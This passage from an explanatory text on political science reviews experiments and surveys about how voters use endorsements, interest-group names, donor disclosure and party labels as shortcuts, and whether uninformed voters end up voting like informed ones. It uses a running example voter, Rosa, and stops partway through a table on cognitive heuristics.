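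Boudreau concluded that the benefit of a cue is fragile and depends on how clear the endorser's incentives are. The strong conditions support this better than the weak ones. It is hard to explain by incentives alone why students earned less with a $5 penalty than with a $1 penalty, and less with a 70% chance of a check than with a 50% chance. Only 39 students faced the $5 penalty and 31 the 50% check. With so few people, the lack of a significant gap between skilled and unskilled students doesn't show that the gap had closed. Under the $5 penalty, the top scorers still earned 13 cents more per problem.

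The students also trusted the endorser too little, so they lost some of the benefit of a reliable cue. With a 90% chance of a check, the answer they heard would be right at least 90% of the time, even if the endorser always lied. Anyone who followed it could expect to earn at least 40 cents per problem, but students averaged 25. With a certain check, the answer was always right and following it earned 50 cents, but students averaged 39. When McCubbins and Boudreau later talked to students who had behaved oddly in similar experiments, the students mentioned boredom, mistakes and curiosity about what would happen.

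The students in the laboratory also had less work to do than voters. The experimenter explained the endorser's incentives and read out the cue just before the decision. Lupia points out that in public life, a voter first has to notice a cue and then remember it when making the choice.

### Whether a second source of assurance helps

Boudreau also asked whether two cues are better than one. Her cues were a penalty and a chance of verification, so the experiment tested two safeguards on one endorser's advice. Two weak safeguards worked much better together than separately. Students earned 8 cents per problem when the endorser faced a 30% chance of verification, 17 cents with a $1 penalty, and 26 cents with both. A 70% chance of verification alone gave 16 cents, and adding the $1 penalty raised this to 29.

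Adding a weak safeguard to a strong one made no clear difference. Adding the $1 penalty to a 90% check raised earnings only from 25 to 28 cents, and adding a 30% check to the $15 penalty lowered them from 39 to 38 cents. Boudreau suggested that people save mental effort by using only as many cues as they need. But the safeguards also affected the endorser, who may have lied less often when facing both a penalty and a check. That would have raised students' earnings even if they reasoned the same way.

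Voters more often face two speakers who contradict each other. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave 324 students the same kind of problems, with advice from two experts who had both seen the answer. One expert gained when the students were right and the other when they were wrong, but the students didn't know which was which. In theory the students should have ignored both experts. If the experts disagreed, the students couldn't tell whom to believe, and if the experts agreed, both might be lying.

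Competition alone did little for students on average, but they did better when both experts gave the true answer. The students seem to have assumed that rivals who agree are probably right. This was a sensible rule because both experts had seen the correct answer, so they could agree on a wrong one only if the friendly expert lied. It was rare for both to make false statements. If both had seen the same faulty answer sheet, they could have honestly agreed on a wrong answer.

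Small penalties also worked better with two experts than with one. Boudreau and McCubbins found no significant difference in how often the experts told the truth under penalties of $1, $5 and $15. This may be because an expert gains less from lying when a rival is likely to contradict the lie, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

In their most surprising result, students who always received conflicting recommendations made better decisions than students who worked alone. The recommendations conflicted because, when the experts could exchange reasons, the friendly one always told the truth and the hostile one always lied. The students apparently did better because they could judge some of the reasons for themselves.

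The 1998 model cannot represent this kind of learning, because its speaker says only "better" or "worse". Landa (2019), in *Information, Knowledge, and Deliberation*, objects that Lupia and McCubbins replaced the question of how to make sense of too much information with the question of whom to trust. Landa argues that listeners can also test an argument against what they already believe. A good argument, like the solution to a puzzle, may be hard to find but easy to recognise. This test works less well for technical claims. The students could follow the experts' reasons because they had studied mathematics, but Rosa has no similar way to test a forecast of wholesale electricity prices.

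Landa also thinks trusted cues can make voters' understanding worse. People gather around leaders they rightly trust, so they hear arguments from only one side. If Rosa listens only to the consumer association, she may never hear the opposing campaign mention that prices will peak in the early evening. She wouldn't need to trust that campaign to see why it matters, because she knows when her mother runs the dialysis machine.

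## Endorsements from interest groups

In the laboratory, the experimenter tells people what an adviser stands to gain, but a voter reading a leaflet usually gets only a name. Often it is the name of an interest group, an organisation such as a trade union or a business lobby that tries to influence policy without running for office. Candidates evidently think these endorsements help them. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, found that half of the candidates they checked in one state's voter pamphlets mentioned support from an interest group.

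### From a name to a vote

Suppose Rosa wants higher taxes on the rich to fund help for poorer households. She reads that Americans for Prosperity, one of the most active groups in American elections, has endorsed her representative in Congress. The group opposes higher taxes. To use the endorsement, Rosa has to know what the group wants, compare that with what she wants, and decide whether the endorsement counts for or against the representative. Here it should count against, because a politician who pleases opponents of redistribution has probably voted against it.

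She could go wrong at any of these points. She can learn little from the group's name, since almost everyone favors prosperity. She may know that the group is pro-business but not what that implies for a particular bill, or she may have no settled view of the bill herself. Or she may know all this and still take the endorsement as praise, without considering who gave it.

Mistaking a group's aims is worse than ignoring its endorsement. Suppose Americans for Prosperity endorses 80% of the representatives who oppose redistribution and 5% of those who favour it, and Rosa initially thinks her representative is equally likely to be on either side. If the group endorses him and she knows its aims, her estimate that he favours redistribution should fall from 50% to 6%. If she mistakenly thinks the group favours redistribution, and so reverses the two rates, her estimate rises to 94%. If she never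 saw the endorsement, her estimate would stay at 50%.

Earlier theorists mostly assumed that voters disregard endorsements from groups they don't know, so these endorsements are at worst harmless. Broockman and colleagues doubted this. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who don't know others' opinions tend to assume that others agree with them. If voters do the same with interest groups, they will mistake praise from an unfamiliar group that opposes their views for praise from one that shares them. The researchers call this *heuristic projection*.

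### What people think the groups stand for

In their first study, in October 2017, Broockman and colleagues asked 3,178 Americans to rate how liberal or conservative interest groups were on a seven-point scale. Each person rated two of the 45 groups with the largest campaign receipts in 2016. The researchers took the groups' actual leanings from a measure based on campaign finance records.

About 40% of the answers were "don't know", and another 15% were the midpoint of the scale, which often means the same thing. People were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. Everyone rated groups from the same list, but respondents most often assigned the groups their own politics, whether liberal, moderate or conservative. Liberals were more likely to call a conservative group liberal or moderate than conservative, and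 conservatives made the opposite mistake about liberal groups.

A person might be unsure whether a group counts as "conservative" and still know which policies it supports, so the researchers also named pairs of opposing groups and asked which was more likely to favour a specific policy. About three quarters of people correctly said that the Brady Campaign to Prevent Gun Violence was more likely than the National Rifle Association (NRA) to support background checks for gun buyers. On most of the other pairs, people did little better than chance. Only 24% correctly chose Prosperity PAC over the Jobs, Opportunities, and Education PAC on expanding access to charter schools, perhaps because the second name has "education" in it.

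### Ratings of people's own representatives

People who say "don't know" in a survey might sensibly ignore the group when they vote. To test this, Broockman and colleagues showed 3,958 people real ratings of their own representatives in Congress in 2018, then repeated the experiment with 3,892 people in 2020. The second experiment is the stronger test because they registered their predictions before running it, whereas they noticed the signs of projection only after the first survey.

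Respondents first said how they would vote on eight or nine bills from a list of 17 that Congress had voted on. They then saw their representative's name and party, along with a score out of 100 from a randomly selected interest group. In 2018, three quarters of the sample saw no score and served as a control group. Finally, everyone guessed how the representative had voted on the same bills.

Study 2a tested whether the scores made these guesses more accurate. The researchers matched each group with a bill close to its main concern. For example, a high score from the League of Conservation Voters suggested that a representative had opposed a bill to let people spray pesticides near waterways without a permit. People who saw no score guessed 68% of the votes correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Seeing a relevant score lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in 2018 and raised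 it by 1.7 points in 2020. The 2018 change is indistinguishable from no effect, and almost all of the 2020 gain came from one group, the Human Rights Campaign, which works for LGBT rights. Given the margins of error, the true average benefit is unlikely to be much more than 3 points. Even people who answered every question correctly on a political knowledge quiz showed no statistically clear improvement.

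Respondents overwhelmingly understood that a high score meant the group usually agreed with the representative, but they couldn't tell what that agreement implied.

Study 2b used the same guesses to count the bills on which people thought their representative had voted as they would have. That count was 0.36 bills higher after a positive rating than after a negative one. With eight or nine bills in total, this is a modest difference of about 4 percentage points per bill, but it is larger than the gain in accuracy. The effect was bigger when the representative belonged to the other party, so people were not just looking for reasons to like their own side.

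However, a candidate deciding whether to advertise an endorsement is choosing between showing voters a good rating and showing them none, and the evidence on that comparison is weaker. In the 2018 survey, a positive rating raised the count by 0.16 compared with no rating, but this difference could be due to chance. A negative rating lowered the count by 0.21.

Study 3 measured support for the representative with questions about approval, favourability and voting intention. A positive rating led to more support than a negative one, whichever side the group was on. In the 2020 survey the difference was 0.15 standard deviations, roughly a seventh of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' support for representatives of the same party. If people had read the ratings correctly, a high score from a group they disagreed with should have lowered their support. But support did not detectably depend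 on whether the rating implied that the representative had voted as the respondent wished.

People cared how their representatives voted but couldn't work it out from the ratings. When the researchers told the 2018 control group how their representatives had actually voted, as part of a separate project, support for those representatives changed a great deal.

It is less certain that they were projecting. Someone who sees 100 out of 100 may think it sounds like a good score without forming any belief about the group, and Broockman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The first study supports projection more directly, but it didn't measure what people did with an endorsement. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a sentence about what the group wants would correct a false belief but might not help someone who looks only at the score.

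People also project their views onto politicians. *Projection in the Face of Centrism*, for instance, reports that voters in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States tended to assume that a self-declared centrist belonged to their own party. But people can also project opposing views onto those they dislike. *Heroes and Villains* (2025) asked people in Britain and the United States to guess the politics of characters from film and fiction, and found that they were more inclined to assign villains to the opposing side than heroes to their own. So Rosa may assume that an unknown group agrees with her only if she finds it likeable. If its advertisements annoy her, she may wrongly conclude that it opposes her on taxes.

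### Why the insurance votes came out differently

In California in 1988, voters who knew where the insurance industry stood used its position as a reason to vote the other way. Broockman and colleagues' respondents failed to do this. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the insurers' interests were obvious. Any driver can see that an insurance company would like to charge more and pay out less. Rosa can't learn anything about taxes from the name "Americans for Prosperity" unless she already knows the group.

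Voters also had less to work out in 1988. A voter who knew that insurers opposed a measure knew which outcome they wanted. When a group endorses a candidate, a voter still has to infer from the endorsement how the candidate would vote on many different bills.

The exceptions in the newer research fit this explanation. The little knowledge Broockman and colleagues found came mostly from politically knowledgeable people rating groups with clear names, such as the National Pro-Life Alliance and Gun Owners of America. The researchers suggest the NRA may be another exception because of its press coverage and large, active membership.

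The two studies also involved different people. The voters who used the cue in 1988 had found it themselves, whereas Broockman and colleagues gave it to people who might never have noticed it. Someone who finds an endorsement herself is more likely to know the group behind it. Together, the results suggest that Rosa can safely use the power company's opposition to Measure 12, but could easily misread the same message from a group the company funds under a name like "Citizens for Reliable Energy."

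Broockman and colleagues acknowledge limits to their findings. In their surveys, no rival campaign told people what the groups stood for, whereas a challenger in a contested election would have good reason to tell Rosa that Americans for Prosperity opposes the taxes she wants. The effects might also be short-lived, and voter guides might put endorsements in a context that makes them easier to interpret. The researchers therefore leave open whether projection changes real elections, and conclude only that scholars should stop assuming that group endorsements help.

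Groups can change votes in real elections. Rogers and Middleton's *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns* reports a field experiment with a political committee's mailings on Oregon ballot initiatives in 2008, which involved around 18% of the state's households. The mailings won votes both for and against initiatives, and two initiatives would probably have passed without the campaign to reject them. The experiment does not show whether the voters who were persuaded knew what the committee wanted.

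Some evidence supports the idea that competition limits the damage. In *Ads and Editorials*, Lesenyie found that giving people arguments from both sides of a ballot proposition made interest groups' advertisements less persuasive.

### Telling voters who paid

Disclosure laws make campaigns reveal who funds them, so that voters can learn what an unfamiliar group's name doesn't tell them. Researchers have tested this mostly with attack advertisements. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, showed people an advertisement from a fictional campaign and varied its sponsor. The attack worked better when it came from an unknown group than from a candidate. People may assume that an unknown group is on their side, although they may also discount what candidates say about their rivals. Revealing the group's donors removed its advantage. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013)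 ran a similar experiment in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* and found that people supported the attacked candidate more after learning who had funded the attack.

In the experiment by Ridout and colleagues, disclosure did not favour groups with small donors over groups with large donors. People may not have worked out what the donors wanted, and may simply have become warier once they saw that somebody was paying. General wariness protects voters against misleading advertisements, but it also makes them discount honest ones.

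A disclosure that gives only the sponsor's name may achieve very little. In experiments based on state disclosure rules, Lesenyie found that an advertisement with a "veiled" disclosure usually had the same effect as one with no disclosure. People generally treated unknown groups as credible and took their advice, and a name like "Citizens for Safety" could deceive them.

More detailed information doesn't help people who don't read it. The Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against disclosure rules, describes an experiment on a ballot issue in which some participants could read news articles about who was funding the campaign. Participants opened the two most detailed articles least often. Those with access to basic funding information were no better than those without it at identifying which groups supported the measure, and those with access to the detailed articles did only marginally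 better. Participants learned more from voter guides, which contained information the groups had volunteered.

*Following the Money?* is the most relevant test for ballot measures. Boudreau and MacKenzie asked people for their opinions on initiatives in a real election. Some respondents saw who had donated to the campaigns, while others saw the parties' positions, a nonpartisan expert's information about the policy, or nothing extra. Across the whole sample, donor information changed opinions about as much as party positions or expert information did. But it had a negligible effect on uninformed citizens, the voters whom defenders of cues expect to benefit most. These citizens had trouble inferring what the donors wanted and relating it to their own interests.

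A donor's name alone may not help a voter judge a measure. If the leaflet against Measure 12 lists a holding company as its main funder, Rosa learns nothing useful until somebody tells her that the holding company owns the power company. Broockman and colleagues cite studies in which people drew the right conclusion once they got that kind of explanation. A disclosure that stated the donor's business and what the donor stood to lose would probably help her more than a longer list of names.

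Recent work on candidates gives little reason to think that group ties alone carry much information. *Card-Carrying Members on the Ballot* (2025) tested whether officeholders' group affiliations changed how people rated them, and found that few partisan groups had a significant effect. It also found some evidence that well-regarded nonpartisan groups could reduce hostility among the other party's supporters.

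*Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice* followed 31,254 people through the 2024 primary and general elections in 27 congressional districts. Learning that they agreed with a candidate on an issue made people about 14 percentage points more likely to vote for that candidate, in both primaries and general elections. The study concludes only that group endorsements "may also affect choices". Primary voters knew less about which candidate was closest to their views, because all the candidates in a primary belong to the same party. General election voters seemed to choose more successfully by inferring candidates' positions from their parties' reputations.

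## Party labels

A party label carries a reputation that the party's politicians have built over many votes. If Rosa knows only that a candidate for Congress is a Democrat, she can still guess fairly safely that the candidate would vote to raise the minimum wage. The label should also be harder to misread than the name of an interest group, because the same few parties run in every election and argue in public about what they want.

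### Evidence or loyalty

Researchers disagree about why people follow their party. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, contrasts two explanations. The first is that voters use the party's position as evidence. A voter who cares what a policy does but has no time to study it assumes that her party has studied it and shares roughly her goals. The second is that voters follow their party out of loyalty. People who identify with a party find it distressing to disagree with it, as *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* describes, so they reason their way towards its position.

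Both explanations predict that a voter who knows nothing else will follow her party. Their predictions differ when a party backs a policy its supporters would normally reject and the supporters can see what is in it. Suppose Rosa's party has always defended help with heating costs but now supports a bill that would cut her grant from $600 a year to $200. She might reasonably assume the bill has some merit if she has heard only that the party supports it. If she treats the party's position as evidence, she should rely mostly on the figures once she reads them, oppose the bill, and perhaps trust the party a little less next time. If she follows the party out of loyalty, she will find a reason to support the bill even after reading the figures.

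This test is imperfect because even a voter who cares only about policy might stay with her party after reading the bill, if she thinks the party knows something about the bill's effects that she doesn't.

### When the party backs the wrong policy

The best-known evidence for loyalty comes from *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003). Cohen gave 79 students, all committed liberals or conservatives, what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan paying almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance, for up to eight years. Others read about a stringent plan paying $250 a month, with partial insurance, for a year and a half. Students also read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. They then rated their own support from 1 to 7.

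| Students and party in favour | Generous plan | Stringent plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 5.70 |
| Liberals, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, Republicans in favour | 6.13 | 4.86 |
| Conservatives, Democrats in favour | 2.38 | 3.00 |

Liberals liked the harsh plan when Democrats backed it, and conservatives gave their highest rating to the lavish one when Republicans did. The students could tell the plans apart, since in a second study liberals who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. When the party positions were added, liberals rated a stringent Democratic plan at 5.00 and a generous Republican one at 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare were no less affected. In a third study, conservatives who saw the party positions remembered about as many details of the plans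 as those who didn't, so they had not skipped the text. Most students denied that their party had much influence on their opinion.

One result fits the evidence explanation better. Both liberals and conservatives tended to rate a plan more highly when it went against the reputation of the party backing it. A Republican endorsement of generous welfare is surprising, so it may suggest that the plan has unusual merits. The newspaper report also quoted politicians' arguments, which could have persuaded students on their own. When Cohen dropped the quotations in a follow-up with 29 liberals, Democratic opposition still lowered support for the generous plan considerably, from 5.20 to 4.07, but this left the students neutral rather than opposed.

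Party labels had less effect in larger experiments that gave people more detail about the policy. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) describes two experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults, who read a 16-paragraph news article about changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Ten of the paragraphs differed depending on whether the changes expanded coverage or cut it. Some versions left out the parties, and others reported that most Democrats supported the changes and most Republicans opposed them, or the reverse. Switching from expansion to cuts moved attitudes by 21% to 28% of the length of the scale, while swapping the parties' positions moved them by 9% to 11%. By the same measure, Bullock puts the effect of swapping the parties in Cohen's studies at 25% to 43%.

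Cohen picked students with strong party ties for his experiments and gave them a paragraph or two about the policy, while Bullock gave adults much more to read. Most voters are probably less committed to a party than Cohen's students, but they also rarely read ten paragraphs about a bill.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether a leader's position stops people listening to arguments against it. Their experiment used 48 messages with arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and the leader was Donald Trump or Joe Biden, depending on the person's party. The leader's position changed people's attitudes, but the arguments worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed. Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, describes the leader's position and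 the argument as two separate pieces of evidence that people combined. Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 5 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 10. Among people who hear both, support should fall by about 5 points instead of 10.

Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, re-ran the analysis and got the same results. The original experiment rules out a strong form of loyalty, in which partisans refuse to take in anything that contradicts their leader, but it does not show why the leader's position influenced them. It also presented that position without the talking points that partisan media would normally supply.

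Parties can also persuade their supporters to accept unwelcome policies outside the laboratory. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland, where most citizens favour welfare programmes. Voters' preferences shifted towards the cuts their own parties had introduced.

### Who follows the label, and what weakens it

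Kam (2005), in *Who Toes the Party Line?*, examined who relies most on party labels. In the experiments, 309 students read an article about a proposed ban on food irradiation, the treatment of food with radiation to kill germs. The parties had taken no clear stand on the issue, so Kam could present the ban as a Democratic proposal, a Republican one, or neither. Every version contained the same arguments for and against the ban.

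Students who knew little about politics followed their party and made no detectable use of their general attitude to science. Those who knew more relied less on the party and more on how far they trusted scientific innovation. Kam measured political awareness with four questions about which offices various politicians held. How much students enjoyed thinking, which was measured separately, did not predict who followed the party.

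Cohen's finding that knowledge made no difference may not conflict with this, because Cohen asked students to rate their own knowledge of welfare and had chosen them for their strong views. Knowledge may matter more on a topic like irradiation, where few people have strong views.

An article from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019) describes another experiment, in which people faced an unfamiliar choice between raising money through a sales tax or an income tax. Democrats would support whichever tax their party backed until the researchers explained that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. As the evidence explanation predicts, people used the party's position to fill a gap in their knowledge and relied on it less once they had the relevant fact.

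Warning people about their own bias has had more mixed results. Ferrari told some participants that party cues can lead people to support policies they would reject on careful reflection. When participants were told that Republicans in Congress supported a policy, the warning reduced the cue's effect by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and by 6 points among Democrats, though the second result was only marginally significant. When the parties' positions were reversed, the warning had no significant effect. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, while encouragement to think harder did not measurably do so. Rosa would probably benefit more from one sentence about how the heating bill affects her grant than from advice to think for herself.

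### Senators who break with their party

In congressional elections, voters mostly use the party label to work out how a politician has voted or will vote. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (Dancey and Sheagley 2013) tested this with a 2006 survey that asked Americans how their senators had voted on seven prominent bills. People with a strong interest in politics were the most likely to be right when a senator had voted with her party, and the most likely to be wrong when she had voted against it.

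The likely reason is that interested people know which party their senator belongs to and what that party wants, so they infer how the senator voted. *Information Effects in Politics and Public Policy* (Kelly, 2013) found the same pattern with a different method. Senators serve staggered terms, so only some were campaigning for re-election in 2006. People were more likely to know a senator's party if she was campaigning, and knowing the party made them more accurate about her votes, but only when she had voted with her party.

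These mistakes reduce the reward for independence. In *Yea or Nay*, Donnelly (2019) found that when a senator broke with her party, the vast majority of the other party's supporters still believed she had voted with it. Those who knew how she had voted were more likely to approve of her, but they were too few to help her much.

### Judging a shortcut by how often it works

These errors do not show that interested people were using the label badly. Suppose a senator votes with her party on nine of ten bills. Someone who always goes by the label will be right about those nine votes and wrong about the one against her party. Someone who tosses a coin will be right about five of the ten on average, and has an even chance of being right about the vote against her party. So the person who uses the label will do worse on that vote but much better on her record as a whole.

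This is the core of the defence from *ecological rationality*, an idea from the psychology of decision-making. It judges a shortcut by how often it succeeds in the environment where people use it, and accepts that any simple rule will sometimes fail. People should then rely on the label less where it works less well. *Heuristics in context* (Fortunato and Stevenson, 2019) found that voters did use it less often to infer the votes of less loyal senators than those of loyal ones. But voters did not find a good replacement for the label. *Inferences Made Easy*, a follow-up by Dancey and Sheagley, reports that when senators repeatedly broke with their party, people became much less able to identify those senators' votes and were more often misinformed about them.

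A success rate also counts every vote equally. If the senator's one vote against the party was on whether to go to war, a voter may care about it more than about the other nine combined.

Bergan, Carnahan and Virtue (2023), in *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, tested whether ordinary people can use party labels. By their standard, an ecologically rational shortcut has to be accurate, easy to obtain and easy to apply. They asked 408 people from an online work platform and 72 American state legislators to guess how six unnamed members of Congress had voted on five well-known bills, for a total of 30 guesses each. Four of the bills had split the parties, and the fifth, a pandemic relief law called the CARES Act, had broad support from both. Everyone saw the members' parties, and some also saw details such as sex, religion and military service, which were almost useless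 for predicting votes.

Anyone who assumed a party-line vote on the four divisive bills and a Yes on the CARES Act would have been right all 30 times. The state legislators guessed right 86% of the time and the public 60%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When party was the only information given, the legislators reached 95% and the public 62%. The tenth of the public who paid the most attention to politics averaged only 62%.

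Both groups rated party as a useful clue. The public also rated the other details as moderately useful, while the legislators rated them low. Even so, the extra details hurt the legislators' accuracy, which fell to 80% when they saw all seven. To use the label, people also have to know which party supports a bill, and many don't. Bergan and colleagues concluded that the label is accurate but not easy for ordinary people to use.

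The gap between the two groups may be smaller in the population at large. Only about 1% of the legislators the researchers emailed took part, and they may have been unusually motivated. The online participants earned 50 cents, and the more educated among them did slightly worse, which is a weak sign that some participants weren't trying hard.

In *Congressional Representation*, Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki find a more favourable picture in surveys about 44 votes in the House of Representatives between 2006 and 2018. About two in five people expressed no belief about how their representative had voted on an average bill, but most of the others were right. This is compatible with Bergan and colleagues' finding, because they encouraged people to guess. If two in five people guess blindly and the rest are right two thirds of the time, overall accuracy is 60%.

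### Ballot measures and unfamiliar questions

Party labels help voters less on ballot measures than in candidate elections. A candidate's party helps predict hundreds of future votes, while a measure concerns a single law. Ballots usually don't print a party's name beside a measure, so voters have to find out where the party stands, and the party may be divided or take no position. None of California's insurance measures in 1988 aligned with either party. Even when voters learn their party's position on a measure, they don't necessarily adopt it. Boudreau and MacKenzie (2014), in *Informing the Electorate?*, found that people still used information about the policy, and often moved away from their party when that information gave them strong reasons to.

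Groups allied with a party can give cues in its place, but their effect is hard to predict. *Converting the “union curious”?* (2026) tested endorsements of the Illinois Workers' Rights Amendment, a ballot measure on collective bargaining. In its statistical model, an endorsement from public-sector groups raised support among Democrats by only about one percentage point and lowered it among other respondents by about 10. The paper reports that the endorsement made Democrats 11.3 points more likely than other respondents to favour the measure, but this figure is the difference between those two effects. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the endorsement mainly put off people outside the party.

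Party labels may be less reliable on new technical questions, because a party has no record on them. Rosa's party may have fought over taxes for decades, so on a tax bill she can put both its chance of knowing which option is better for her and its chance of sharing her interests at 0.9. Its position would then be right 86% of the time, by the formula for how often advice is right. But its politicians may have barely discussed hourly electricity prices, which could help some of their voters and hurt others. If the two chances fall to 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, the party's position on Measure 12 would be right only 55% of the time.

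Voters may follow a party label just as readily when the party has no settled view on the issue. Neither party had a settled view on food irradiation, but students who read about it moved towards a ban when Kam attributed the ban to their own party and away from it when she attributed it to the other. On questions like this, the label gives people the least information, and they have the least other knowledge to weigh against it.

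## Whether uninformed voters end up voting like informed ones

Voters seldom depend on a single cue. Before a presidential election, Rosa sees party labels, a few endorsements, some polls and the candidates' faces, and a good cue may correct a bad one. A defender of shortcuts can therefore concede that people misread group names and rely too much on party labels, but still believe that voters choose well overall. To test that belief, researchers have to apply the emulation standard to whole elections.

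### Bartels's simulated electorate

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels used surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to predict how each person would have voted with full information. Like Lupia, he used well-informed people as stand-ins for less informed ones, but he compared only people with similar social and demographic characteristics. The interviewers had rated each person's knowledge of politics on a five-point scale. Bartels estimated how the vote changed among similar people as the rating rose, and based his predictions on those estimates.

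This method allows for knowledge to change different people's votes in different directions. Suppose 60% of poorly informed renters vote to re-elect the president, compared with 45% of well-informed renters who are otherwise similar. Among homeowners, the figures are 40% and 50%. The gap between poorly informed and well-informed voters is 15 points among renters and 10 points among homeowners. If the electorate is split equally between these two poorly informed groups, the average gap is 12.5 points. The errors mostly offset each other in the total, but the president still gets 50% of the vote instead of 47.5%.

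The real elections followed a similar pattern. The average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate was about 10 percentage points away from what it would have been had the voter been fully informed. The gaps were smaller across the whole electorate, but incumbent presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, a later essay for general readers, Bartels described the actual votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. The average election result was off by three points, which is enough to decide a close race.

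In *Reconsidering the Rational Public*, Kuklinski and Quirk (2000) identified two arguments behind the favourable view of uninformed voters. One is that shortcuts let individuals make fairly reliable judgements, and the other is that their mistakes cancel out in a large electorate. Bartels's results count against both.

The second argument draws on a theorem by Condorcet, from the eighteenth century. If 1,001 people each have a 55% chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But voters do not judge independently, because thousands of them may misunderstand the same fact or see the same advertisement. Bartels cites a Texas race for governor in which a large advertising purchase raised support for the candidate by seven points a day later, but the effect had disappeared two days later. If a campaign ran those advertisements on the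 eve of the election, the votes they changed would all go to its candidate.

The result depends more on how lopsided the mistakes are than on how many voters make them. Suppose that, if they were informed, 55 of every 100 voters would choose the challenger and 45 would choose the incumbent. If a fifth of each group votes the wrong way, the challenger still wins with 53%. If a fifth of the challenger's group but only a twentieth of the incumbent's votes the wrong way, fewer voters make mistakes, but the challenger loses with 46%.

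### Whether the informed are a fair comparison

As in Lupia's exit poll, well-informed voters may differ from the rest in more than knowledge. For example, a renter of Rosa's age and income might know a lot about politics because her father ran a union branch and she grew up hearing about it. His influence might also lead her to vote for the candidate the unions like. Rosa might not vote the same way if she learned the same facts, but the simulation would count the father's influence as an effect of knowledge.

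Well-informed people can also be wrong. Bartels notes that in 1988 most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Such partisan errors are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general. So a voter who matched informed voters perfectly might share some of their mistakes.

In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon followed the same people through a campaign and matched voters who became better informed with voters who were similar at the start but did not become better informed. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but by election day there was no significant difference. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until people voted. Sekhon's explanation is that established parties, interest groups and opinion polls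 give Americans cues that voters in new democracies lack.

This is better evidence for shortcuts than a single survey could provide, but it concerns a smaller change in knowledge. People may learn little in one autumn compared with the distance between the bottom and top of Bartels's scale. Sekhon also argues only that the two groups of Americans voted alike, not that either voted well. And Sekhon doubts that anyone can work out who would have won if every voter had been well informed, because candidates and the news media would have behaved differently. That doubt applies more to Bartels's estimates of election results than to the individual gaps.

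### Three correct votes in four

The survey measure of correct voting is based on each voter's own preferences rather than other people's. Lau and colleagues scored each candidate using the voter's party loyalty, policy views and ties to social groups, along with the candidates' characters and the president's record. They gave more weight to topics on which the voter had answered more of the questions, which they took as a sign of interest. They estimated the candidates' actual positions by averaging the perceptions of the more knowledgeable half of the sample.

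By this measure, an average of 75.1% of voters chose correctly in the nine presidential elections from 1972 to 2004. The figure ranged from under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004. Guessing between two candidates would be correct half the time, so 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Bartels thinks even this standard is too lenient, because it takes people's party loyalties, policy views and opinions of the president as given, though any of these may be based on errors. Party loyalty also counts directly towards the score, so someone who always votes for her party starts with an advantage.

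The two methods even give opposite results on which party gains from uninformed voting. Bartels found that it helped Democrats slightly. Lau and colleagues estimated that between 1980 and 2004, Democrats would have received about 6% more of the national vote if everyone had voted correctly. The studies cover periods that overlap only partly, but the larger difference is in what they estimated. Bartels estimated how people would vote if they resembled their better-informed counterparts, while Lau and colleagues estimated which candidate fitted the views people already had. Neither figure reliably measures how many votes a party loses because voters are uninformed.

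The circumstances of an election also affect how often people vote correctly. In the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, a serious third candidate lowered the probability of a correct vote by about 12 percentage points, while a clear ideological difference between the main candidates raised it by about 12. Voters in the most contested states did about 12 points better than those in states the campaigns ignored. A long list of ballot propositions seemed to lower correct voting for president by up to 11 points, perhaps by distracting people, but Lau and colleagues treat this result as tentative because it depended on how they measured distraction.

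### Watching people use shortcuts

None of these surveys shows which shortcuts people used. Critics such as Kuklinski and Quirk want defenders of shortcuts to show that citizens really use a given shortcut and that it improves their judgement. People can know a cue without using it. Rosa may know that the consumer association recommends a Yes on Measure 12, but vote Yes because her neighbour persuaded her. Showing that a shortcut improves judgement also requires a standard for good judgement. *A Tool for All People, but Not All Occasions* (Bower-Bir and D'Amico, 2013) summarises the steps that Kuklinski and Quirk recommended: defining the task, deciding what counts as doing it well, finding an observable sign of that, and measuring people against it.

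Lau and Redlawsk tried to meet both demands with a mock presidential campaign in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (2001). They studied five shortcuts, each of which saves effort but can lead to errors in its own way.

| Shortcut | What it saves the voter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
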